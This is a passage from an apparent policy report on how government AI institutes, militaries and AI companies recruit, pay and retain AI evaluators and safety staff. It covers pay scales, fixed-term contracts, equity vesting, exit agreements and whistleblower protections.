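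The Army says these officers will help set up and manage its AI systems. That description does not mention testing, though an officer who understands how such a system works could become a good tester. None of the services appears to have a separate career field for officers who test AI, so testers would have to come from fields such as engineering, operations research and cyber, and return to those fields to compete for promotion. A tour spent testing AI could help or hurt their chances, depending on how well the promotion board understands the work.

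Civilians can stay in one kind of testing much longer than military testers because up-or-out promotion rules do not apply to them. They often provide the institutional knowledge that is lost when military testers rotate out. But civilians also need opportunities for promotion, and the 2025 cuts abolished senior posts in the Pentagon's operational test office.

The Army also lets some outsiders skip its career ladder. In June 2025 it commissioned several executives from technology companies, including Meta and Palantir, directly as lieutenant colonels in the reserves, where they serve as senior advisers. Captain Ruiz would have needed about 16 years and two successful promotion boards to reach that rank. Direct commissions can bring in knowledge the Army lacks, but they don't help specialists who are already serving.

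### The case for rotation

Rotation has advantages for testing. An officer who has recently served in a combat unit may know how troops use a weapon better than a career tester does, including which procedures tired crews skip. Former testers also take useful knowledge to their next jobs. A programme manager who once ran tests may find a fault early enough to fix it cheaply.

Katz and colleagues provide some support from civilian research. They asked senior managers to rate 18 engineers who had been promoted on the technical ladder, and compared the ratings with records from five years earlier of whom the engineers talked to. Engineers who had talked more with departments such as marketing and manufacturing tended to be rated as stronger contributors (a correlation of 0.66). The sample is small, and good engineers may attract more contacts, but the result fits the idea that specialists benefit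 from knowing how other people use their work.

Rotation also limits capture, in which testers come to share the interests of the programme they are judging. An officer who expects to move on in three years has less reason to protect a friendship with the developers or defend an old judgement. But a programme manager who dislikes a tester's findings may only have to wait for a less experienced replacement.

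The amount of work a posting yields depends heavily on training time. At Cyber Command, new arrivals can take 18 months or more to start their real work. With an 18-month delay, a three-year posting yields 18 months of work, while a six-year posting yields 54 months, three times as much. Skills also fade between technical posts. DiGiovanni, an expert quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, said of cyber operators that "the minute you get off keyboard, you're stale".

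Testers can get most of the protection against capture by changing programmes without leaving testing. Captain Ruiz could have moved from drone software to missile defence after four years, with a short tour in a combat unit in between, and kept most of her skills. That would be a sensible career only if the Army judged her against other testers and counted her second test programme as an advance on the first.

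## Pay and contracts in government AI institutes and cybersecurity agencies

In most governments, a civilian tester's pay depends on grade, much as an officer's depends on rank. Each grade has a minimum and maximum salary, and someone at the maximum gets more only through promotion or a general pay rise. This keeps pay fairly even between people in similar jobs and stops managers from rewarding their friends. It also means that governments set a machine-learning engineer's pay by comparison with other civil servants, while the engineer's other offers come from AI companies.

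Pay limits are most restrictive for the highest-paid staff. Most American federal staff come under the General Schedule, which capped salaries at $195,200 in 2025, however scarce their skills. For years, British public bodies have needed Treasury approval to pay anyone £150,000 or more. That may be why the UK AI Security Institute's advertised scale for technical staff stops at £145,000, though this is a guess.

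The institute could probably afford to double its technical staff's salaries if the rules allowed, so its budget does not look like the main obstacle to higher pay. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. If those staff earn £105,000 on average, the middle of the advertised range, doubling their salaries would cost about £10.5 million, or 16 per cent of the budget, before pensions and taxes. The institute would then have less to spend on experiments and grants.

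### An offer of £145,000

The AI Security Institute works around the civil service pay scale by adding an allowance to base salary. In 2025 it advertised Level 7, its highest grade for researchers and engineers, at £145,000, which combined a base salary of £68,770 with a larger "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The institute tells applicants on its *Careers* page that the allowance arrives in the same paycheck and that they can spend it as they like.

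The institute makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. On a base of £68,770 that comes to about £19,900 a year, which brings the whole offer to roughly £164,900. The same rate on the full £145,000 would come to about £42,000, so splitting pay this way saves the government about £22,000 a year on each Level 7 employee.

A pension contribution is also worth less to someone who may not stay long. The main civil service scheme pays a yearly pension of 2.32 per cent of pensionable pay for each year worked, so one year on the 2025 base adds about £1,600 a year to the pension. People who leave with less than two years' service generally keep no pension in the scheme and instead get a refund of their own contributions or transfer the money elsewhere.

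The AI Security Institute changed the split in the spring of 2026. An April advertisement for a *Research Scientist* still listed the old base salaries, but the institute had introduced new ones by early June. Its *Expression of Interest* for work on controlling AI agents gives the current scale.

| Level | Total salary | Base in 2025 | Current base | Employer pension contribution on current base |
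|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,600 |

Each base salary rose by 8 to 12 per cent, and the allowance paid with it fell by the same amount in pounds. A Level 7 recruit now gets about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions but the same total salary. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a salary that stays at £145,000 for two years loses about £8,300 in buying power.

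The scale has another weakness as a career ladder. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so promotion to Level 7 adds £10,000 to £20,000 in allowance but nothing to the pension. Level 7 is the top level and has a single pay figure, so the scale shows no further raise for an engineer who joins there, although the institute writes that only "most" offers fall within the scale, which leaves room for exceptions.

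How much pay people give up by joining the institute depends on where they would otherwise work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness post at $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary was then worth about £410,000, or 2.8 times the top of the institute's scale. That ratio overstates the gap for an ordinary evaluator, because the OpenAI post was more senior than most Level 7 jobs and American salaries are generally higher. A British university lecturer, though, would usually get a large raise by joining at Level 4. An institute with a pay scale like this should find it easier to keep biologists and social scientists than people who can train large models.

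The allowance also creates a pay gap between researchers and operations staff. The AI Security Institute's *Head of Business Operations* advertisement offered £67,250 to £79,440 for running much of the organisation, about what a Level 3 researcher earns. Someone in that post may resent this, but the allowance exists because researchers get more offers from AI companies than good operations managers do.

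### Two-year appointments

The institute had to get around hiring rules as well as pay rules. British law normally requires departments to fill civil service posts through fair and open competition, which is slow. The candidates the institute wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it.

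Departments can approve such exceptions themselves for posts below Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (roughly director level), initially for up to two years. Posts at or above that level need the Commission's approval. For the institute, the Commission tried "class approvals", which let a department hire several people under agreed conditions without seeking approval for each one. The conditions covered the type of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later allowed the department more exceptions and extended class approvals to other organisations.

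Appointments made this quickly are temporary. The Commission's list *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) contains 15 appointments to the institute, all approved for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. The list also includes several software and research engineers, because the Commission classifies a post by its salary as well as its grade, and an engineer with no staff can be paid enough to count as a director.

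The list does not show what share of the institute's staff have such contracts, because it leaves out lower-paid appointments and the institute also recruits through open competition. But DSIT, the science and technology department that houses the institute, said in its *Response* to an information request about appointments since July 2024 that many of its recent exceptions were for short-term technical staff at the institute.

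Fixed-term contracts make it harder to keep staff, however happy they are. Suppose an institute employs 100 specialists on two-year contracts, with start dates spread evenly. Fifty contracts expire each year. To limit the resulting losses to 10 people a year, or 10 per cent of staff, the institute has to extend or replace 40 of those contracts in time. A specialist who has heard nothing six months before the end date would be sensible to start talking to other employers, even if the institute intends to keep them.

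A two-year contract can suit an academic on leave or a company researcher who wants to try government, and some of these people would never apply for a permanent post. It works less well when the institute wants to keep someone good.

### Why staff accept less

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute has drawn top technical people into government although it pays less than the private sector. Their evidence is the Commission's account of its own hiring scheme, which covers recruitment but not how long people stay. Still, the institute built a technical team of more than 100 in under three years despite the lower pay.

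Many employers, especially public and charitable ones, have a mission, and some workers care whether it succeeds. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, 2005) argues that an employer whose staff share its mission can get more effort from them for less money.

In a simple version of their model, a worker's effort *e* is the chance that a project succeeds, and costs the worker ½*e*². Success is worth 1 to the employer, who pays a bonus *b* if it happens. It is also worth *θ* to the worker, for reasons unconnected with money. Fixed pay is at the lowest acceptable level, which we can count as zero. The worker gains *e*(*b* + *θ*) − ½*e*² and so chooses *e* = *b* + *θ*. The employer then keeps (1 − *b*)(*b* + *θ*) on average, which is largest when

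*b* = (1 − *θ*)/2.

Workers who care more get a smaller bonus but still put in more effort. Their effort is (1 + *θ*)/2, where *θ* is how much they care. If another employer offers a worker more than this arrangement does, the bonus has to be high enough to match that offer.

For example, an evaluator with *θ* = 0.4 might have a best outside offer worth 0.2. Her bonus is 0.3, her effort is 0.7 and her average pay is 0.21. Her net gain of 0.245 exceeds the outside offer, so she stays. If she did not care about the mission at all, the employer would have to pay her an average of 0.40, nearly twice as much, to match the outside offer.

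Now suppose that a new minister changes the institute's purpose and her *θ* falls to 0.1. At the old bonus her effort drops to 0.4 and her gain to 0.08, well below the outside offer, so she leaves. The employer could keep her by raising the bonus to 0.53, which would increase average pay by 60 per cent, to 0.34, and would still be better off than if she left. A company could approve that raise quickly. A public institute with a fixed pay scale probably could not offer it at all, so after a change of mission it may lose staff whom a company could keep by paying more.

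Institutes mostly pay salaries rather than bonuses for success, which makes their pay easier to compare with outside offers. Someone with an offer of £200,000 will take £145,000 only if the mission, colleagues and working conditions are worth at least £55,000 a year to them. They will stay only if those benefits remain worth that much every year, including years when the minister has other priorities.

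The mission also has to be achievable. The institute promises recruits access to unreleased models but has no legal power to make companies provide it. In September 2026, according to Politico reporting that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. A longer interruption would have left evaluators with much less to evaluate, even though their salary and mission would have stayed the same.

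### The renamings of 2025

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats both changes as signs of a narrower remit and part of a wider move away from testing for catastrophic risks before release, though it adds that each had its own cause. If Besley and Ghatak are right, staff who joined to work on safety would be expected to start leaving, especially from the teams whose work moved furthest from it.

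The London institute's work changed less than its name. Five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, as Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported. By June 2026 the project had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. The institute's advertisements after the renaming still listed the possible loss of control over AI among its concerns. All 15 appointments on the Commission's list also came after the renaming, and one was a lead engineer for societal impacts, a subject that a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded.

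The best-known departure came more than a year later, when Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit. He wrote that his reasons for joining "continue to hold", called the institute his favourite job to date and thought that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased. He had a reason to be polite, since he planned to keep advising the institute, but he also invited other senior researchers to apply for his job, which people who are quietly disillusioned don't usually do.

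Other staff left with Irving. At least two members of the alignment team became founders of the nonprofit, Resolution, and more of the institute's researchers were to join them. The founders wanted to combine theoretical approaches that are now scattered among small groups, and to stay outside the AI companies in case they needed "to yell". They had no complaint about the institute's new name. They seem to have been drawn by Resolution's mission rather than put off by the institute's.

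The institute competes for staff with Resolution as well as with AI companies. As a nonprofit, Resolution can offer a similar mission without the civil service pay scale. Within months it had a $160 million grant, described in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is nearly twice the institute's annual budget. Resolution expects to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

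The American institute's renaming brought a larger change of purpose. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. Someone who had joined to study catastrophic risks could reasonably have felt that the job had changed, although CAISI still tests models. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left in February 2025, soon after the change of president and four months before the renaming.

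The American institute's mission changed more than the British one's, so it should be the better test of whether a renaming drives staff out, but there is no public count of how many left before and after the renaming. Neither case gives the prediction much support, and the British evidence, which is more extensive, counts modestly against it. A proper test would require both a mission that really changed and a list of who left, and so far no institute has supplied both.

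### Changes of leadership in London

The institute's founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted in 2025 to interim director general for AI in the parent department. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him, also on an interim basis, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott moved again in August 2026, to lead an AI Taskforce at the centre of government.

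Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, took on a second job as the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains involved as vice-chair. The institute's careers page now describes Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff.

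In June 2026 the AI Security Institute, which has about 200 people, advertised for two equal leaders. Its *Director AISI* advertisement makes the director responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer responsible for the science. This is a kind of dual ladder at the top of the organisation. Technical ladders usually carry less influence than management ones, but this arrangement should protect research from that if the two leaders really have equal influence. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

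Ilott's moves look more like normal career progression than a resignation, because a civil servant who runs a small institute well can expect to be offered a bigger job. None of the changes looks like a protest. The pay scale encourages such moves, since the next raise usually comes with a new post. But an evaluator who joined on a two-year contract in the summer of 2025 had seen the director, chief technology officer and chief scientist all change by the end of 2026.

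It is hard to tell from vacancies how well the AI Security Institute is coping. On 12 October 2026 it had eight listings, but at least four of them, including one for research directors, only invited expressions of interest. In November its careers page showed no open technical roles. The team may have been full, or the new directors may have wanted to settle their plans before hiring.

### Washington, Brussels and Tokyo

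CAISI has had a harder time keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign as director after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over a week later. He resigned on 20 July, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, took on the CAISI role as well.

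The Commerce Department promised CAISI a new director within weeks. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published by ABC News. The article called the centre "tiny" and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. That removes one reason a scientist might have accepted a federal salary. If work at an AI company disqualifies people from leading the centre, many of the best-qualified candidates would be ineligible at any salary.

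NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page mentions both ordinary federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements as ways to work at CAISI. Guest researchers typically stay on another employer's payroll, which gets around the federal pay ceiling. In 2025 the American and British governments also agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. Visiting staff can bring scarce skills quickly, but their careers depend on the employer that pays them, and most will go back to it.

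The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, relies heavily on a similar mixture of permanent officials, temporary and contract agents, and experts whom national governments lend and continue to pay. A contract agent in the Commission's own departments can normally stay for no more than six years, three times the first term of a British exception. This limit is a kind of up-or-out rule, because the specialist must then have passed a competition for a permanent post or leave. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officials, since the office enforces a law as well as testing models. Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, became its first head in 2024.

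Japan's AI Safety Institute started in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already ran cybersecurity programmes. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance group Sompo. The institute began with a few dozen people, many of them on loan from ministries, research bodies and companies. In late 2025 the government announced that it wanted to expand the institute to about 200 people, to match Britain's. Borrowing staff is a sensible way to start an institute quickly, but an institute of 200 would need many people who expect to build a career there, and Japan will have to decide what grades and pay to offer them.

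### The Cyber Talent Management System

The AI institutes are too new to show what happens to special pay arrangements over a decade. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began seeking an alternative to the federal pay scale for its cybersecurity staff much earlier. Congress gave it the power to set its own hiring and pay rules for them in December 2014, but the department took nearly seven years to open the resulting Cyber Talent Management System, in November 2021.

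Federal officials usually start by describing a job's duties and assigning it a grade, then look for someone with the education or years of service that the grade requires. Under the new system, applicants don't need a degree. They take tests and work through simulated problems, and the department sets their pay according to their skills and the market. Salaries could go as high as the vice-president's, which was $255,800 in 2021, and in a few cases to $332,100. Raises were to depend on contribution to the mission instead of time served.

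In principle this fixes most of what specialists dislike about public employment, including having to manage people to earn more, but hiring started slowly. The department hoped to fill 150 priority posts in 2022, and seems to have hired in the low hundreds over the first three years, a small part of its cyber workforce. The higher pay ceiling could not help much while tests, clearances and approvals still took months, because a candidate with another offer would have taken it by then. Britain's institute instead kept a fairly low pay ceiling and got permission to hire quickly.

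The American system also had a flaw: new recruits served three years of probation, when most federal employees serve one. Probationary staff are the easiest to dismiss, so these specialists were unusually exposed when DHS cut its cybersecurity agency in 2025. At that point, someone hired in 2022 for rare skills could have less protection than a clerk hired in 2023. The system remained in force after the cuts, but a specialist considering an offer under it now has to wonder how secure the job is. There seems to be no published figure for how many of its recruits stayed for two or three years, so nobody outside the department can say whether better pay kept them longer.

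An older scheme at the same agency had the opposite problem of keeping too many people. The agency spent about $138 million from 2020 to 2024 on a supplement meant to retain cybersecurity staff. In September 2025, the department's inspector general found that the agency had paid it to some 240 people whose jobs were not mainly about cybersecurity. Managers are under pressure to include more of their staff in such a supplement, and each addition leaves less for the people it was meant for. The British institute's technical allowance could also spread to staff it was not meant for. Its sharp division between technical and other jobs makes that less likely for now, but causes some bad feeling in the operations team.

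### Published turnover figures

None of the AI institutes appears to publish a staff turnover rate. DSIT, the British institute's parent department, publishes monthly figures on staff numbers by grade and total payroll costs. These include the institute's employees but don't list them separately. Even separate figures would show only the net change in staff numbers, not how many people left.

The Civil Service Commission's list of exceptions is more useful for measuring retention, although the Commission publishes it to keep hiring honest. It gives the name, job and approved term of each senior appointee. If the appointees started soon after the Commission recorded their appointments, the first of the 15 terms should end around April 2027 and the last around October 2027. By the end of 2027, anyone could check online how many of the 15 still work at the institute and where the others went.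 This would be a small sample of the institute's best-paid recruits, but it would provide the first real retention rate for a government AI institute.

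## Equity, vesting and the terms of leaving

AI companies can offer their staff part ownership, which a government institute cannot. A new employee usually receives a grant of shares, or of options to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The grant vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over about four years. People who leave early keep what has vested and forfeit the rest. Many schedules also include a wait before anything vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual wait as a year, after which the first 25 per cent vests at once.

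A company's equity terms can keep staff from leaving, keep them quiet after they leave, or do both.

### What an evaluator forfeits after 18 months

Suppose an evaluator receives 4,800 shares worth $100 each, which vest at 100 a month for four years. If she leaves after 18 months, she keeps 1,800 shares worth $180,000 and forfeits 3,000 worth $300,000. A one-year wait before any shares vest would not change either figure, because the first 12 months' shares would all vest on her first anniversary. The wait would affect her only if she left before then.

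| Leaves after | Keeps, with no wait | Keeps, with a one-year wait | Forfeits, with no wait | Forfeits, with a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $110,000 | $0 | $370,000 | $480,000 |
| 12 months | $120,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| 18 months | $180,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 36 months | $360,000 | $360,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| 48 months | $480,000 | $480,000 | $0 | $0 |

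Suppose an employee earns $10,000 in shares for each month of work but must stay a year before receiving any. After 11 months, working one more month gets her $120,000 in shares, compared with $10,000 if there were no wait. The wait's added incentive to stay is therefore strongest just before it ends and disappears afterwards.

The $300,000 she forfeits by leaving at 18 months is pay for another 30 months of work, not a fine for leaving. It comes to $120,000 a year, which another employer could match. Matching it gets much harder if the company grows. If the share price triples, her remaining shares bring in $360,000 a year, while a rival that offers her a new grant worth $480,000 over four years is offering $120,000 a year. A government institute would fall even further short. This incentive to stay ends in month 48, when the grant runs out, but employers often make additional grants before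 then so that staff always have unvested shares to lose.

### Turning shares into money

Vested equity can still keep people at a company if it is hard to sell. Many start-ups require leavers to exercise their options within about 90 days or lose them. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), Anthropic's employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91 when the company went public. Before then, someone with 100,000 options at that price would have needed $291,000 to buy the shares, and possibly much more for tax, with no public market to sell them in. Anthropic may have given leavers more time, but under the 90-day rule, anyone without that much cash would have had good reason to stay.

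Some private companies arrange for investors to buy shares from staff. OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. Such a sale makes it easier to leave, because people with a few million dollars can afford to join a charity or take a year off. But it also removes a reason to leave, since someone who needs money for a house no longer has to find an employer that pays more in cash. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger among safety staff.

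Competition for staff has also shortened the wait before new employees receive their first shares. OpenAI cut it from 12 months to six in April 2025, xAI made a similar change that summer, and OpenAI abolished the wait in December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI reportedly wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025). That reason applies well to assurance staff. In the example, an evaluator who lost her job for opposing a launch in her tenth month would forfeit $100,000 in earned shares under the old one-year wait but keep them under the new rule. The change also means that a disappointed recruit loses less money by resigning early.

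In 2026, Anthropic employees had to wait six months for their first shares to vest. Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, resigned that September over the danger of future models. He left two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving them up probably made his warning more credible, because he could point out that he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still owned shares from his time at OpenAI. One public resignation is weak evidence of how well the wait retains staff in general.

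### The 2024 OpenAI exit agreements

Departing employees ordinarily lose only their unvested equity, but OpenAI's exit documents also put vested equity at risk. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that employees who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement banned employees for life from criticizing OpenAI, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach.

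These terms did little to make anyone stay, because an employee who was willing to sign could leave with all vested shares. They did make it expensive to criticise the company after leaving. In the invented example, an evaluator who leaves after 18 months gives up $300,000 in future shares, and would lose another $180,000 if she then criticised the company. After 48 months she gives up nothing by leaving, but criticism would cost her $480,000. Because the penalty grows as shares vest, the people with the most experience of the company would lose the most money by criticising it.

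Daniel Kokotajlo, who later estimated OpenAI's losses of AGI safety staff, refused to sign his exit agreement when he resigned in April 2024. He expected to lose his OpenAI equity, which made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Most people would find that very hard, so it would be unreasonable to conclude that a colleague who signed had no concerns.

Piper's first story appeared on 17 May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* and *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* both report that he said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published a second story with documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power over employees'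 equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they made his account harder to accept.

Within days OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees to confirm that it would not cancel their vested equity and to release them from the ban on criticism. The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, and former employees still had to protect confidential information. Outsiders could not easily check that everyone had received the message, because anyone still bound by the old terms was not free to say so.

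Even if OpenAI never cancelled any vested shares, as Altman said, the threat of cancellation could still keep former staff quiet. William Saunders, a member of the superalignment team, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about safety at OpenAI. The timing is consistent with the agreement having kept him quiet earlier, though he may have had other reasons.

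In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company, like OpenAI, had included bans on criticism in some of its standard severance agreements. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

### Notice periods and non-competes at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind puts some departing researchers on garden leave, a period of months when they are paid but do not work, which can delay their next job without affecting their shares. According to Al-Sibai in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*, these terms apply to some staff in Britain, and few have to wait a full year. Someone on garden leave is still employed while serving out their notice and generally cannot start another job, whereas a non-compete clause applies after the job ends and blocks only work for competitors. A long notice period could therefore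 delay a safety researcher's move to the UK AI Security Institute, but a non-compete probably would not.

Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025) reported that Google defends the terms as normal for the market and says it applies them selectively to protect its interests. A researcher who knows how the next model works could save a rival months of effort, and nobody can prove afterwards where an idea came from. Critics quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) objected that a year is a very long time in AI and that the clauses may push researchers abroad. California voids most non-competes, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use them for their San Francisco staff.

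Some evidence from outside AI suggests that non-competes reduce movement between employers. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed a wider set of laws. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that moves between employers among Michigan inventors then fell relative to those in states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger for people in narrow technical fields, and many AI safety researchers work in such fields. Even so, Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind has been losing large numbers of researchers to rivals. Nobody has published how many of its safety staff have non-competes.

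Paid leave may also keep people quiet until it ends, because they are still employees and owe their employer a duty of loyalty. The clearest harm to the field is lost work. If ten safety researchers each spend six months on leave, the field loses five person-years of research.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and made many of its staff rich, at least on paper. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. The average is misleading because early hires own so much. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each. If that is right, the median employee holds about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

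Anthropic's staff cannot sell all their shares yet. After a listing, insiders normally accept a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell, so that heavy selling does not push down the price. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent on the first day, and Fore reports that another 35 per cent becomes available after the company's results for 2026. In between, MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four dates from 15 December to 2 February on which more insider shares come out of lock-up.

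A lock-up gives staff less reason to stay than vesting does. The first-day allowance covered former employees as well as current ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), so people who resign before they can sell their vested shares do not lose them. But someone who needs the cash before leaving, perhaps to start a nonprofit, may well wait until after the annual results. If the listing leads many people to leave, they are more likely to do so in spring 2027 than in the first few weeks.

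Unvested shares still give newer staff a financial reason to stay. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Paul Kedrosky, an investor, estimates the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. On a four-year schedule with equal monthly vesting, half the staff would then have earned less than a fifth of their first grant. Early hires are the freest to leave, and most of them came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The listing has therefore weakened the financial reason to stay for the group that cares most about safety, though its members may also be the most likely to stay for reasons other than money.

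Nobody outside the company knows how many employees have sold shares. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but that figure does not show who sold them. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the prospect of mass departures. By early December, nobody had published a count of departures or reported a wave of them among safety staff, but two weeks is too short to conclude much.

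Anthropic had tried to prepare for the change. It asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to an earlier article by Fore, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. It also considered making all employees sell shares on schedules fixed in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Such a rule would make particular sense for evaluators. An evaluator who sells shares knowing that the next model has failed a safety test and that its release will slip could be trading on inside information.

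### Confidentiality and whistleblower law

Companies have good reasons to keep some of what evaluators know secret. The danger of helping attackers and competitors justifies some limits on publishing safety research, and it applies equally to what former staff say. Conversation logs may contain users' private information. A listed company must be careful not to release market-moving news to a few people before everyone else. Staff may also be franker in internal debates if they don't expect the press to quote them.

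These reasons support rules about confidential information but not a lifelong ban on criticism, which also covers opinions based on public facts. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in a June 2024 open letter. They accepted the need to protect trade secrets but asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to create anonymous ways to report those risks.

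California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these people legal protection. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. They also may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

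The law's protection is narrow in three ways. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. This excludes discrimination and most everyday harms. The law also does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public. Coxon worked on making models more capable and published his warning on X, and either fact would probably have excluded him.

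Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation, and building a dangerous model may be legal. Since its listing, Anthropic has also been subject to the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The Act could protect an evaluator who reports that the company misled investors about a test. It would offer less protection for a general warning about danger, because Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

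British law gives Google DeepMind's London staff broader protection. It covers workers who reveal a likely danger to health or safety, even when nobody has broken the law, and it voids any contract term that would stop them. They can go to the press only under strict conditions, so a researcher would be wise to see a lawyer first.

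## Reporting lines, authority and reorganisations

The law protects some people who take a warning outside their company, but most assurance staff would rather persuade their own managers. Their chances of succeeding depend on whom they report to, what they have the authority to decide, and how long their team lasts before the next reorganisation.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. People can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). Voice takes time and may annoy the boss, so people use it only when they think it might work. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving and try harder to be heard.

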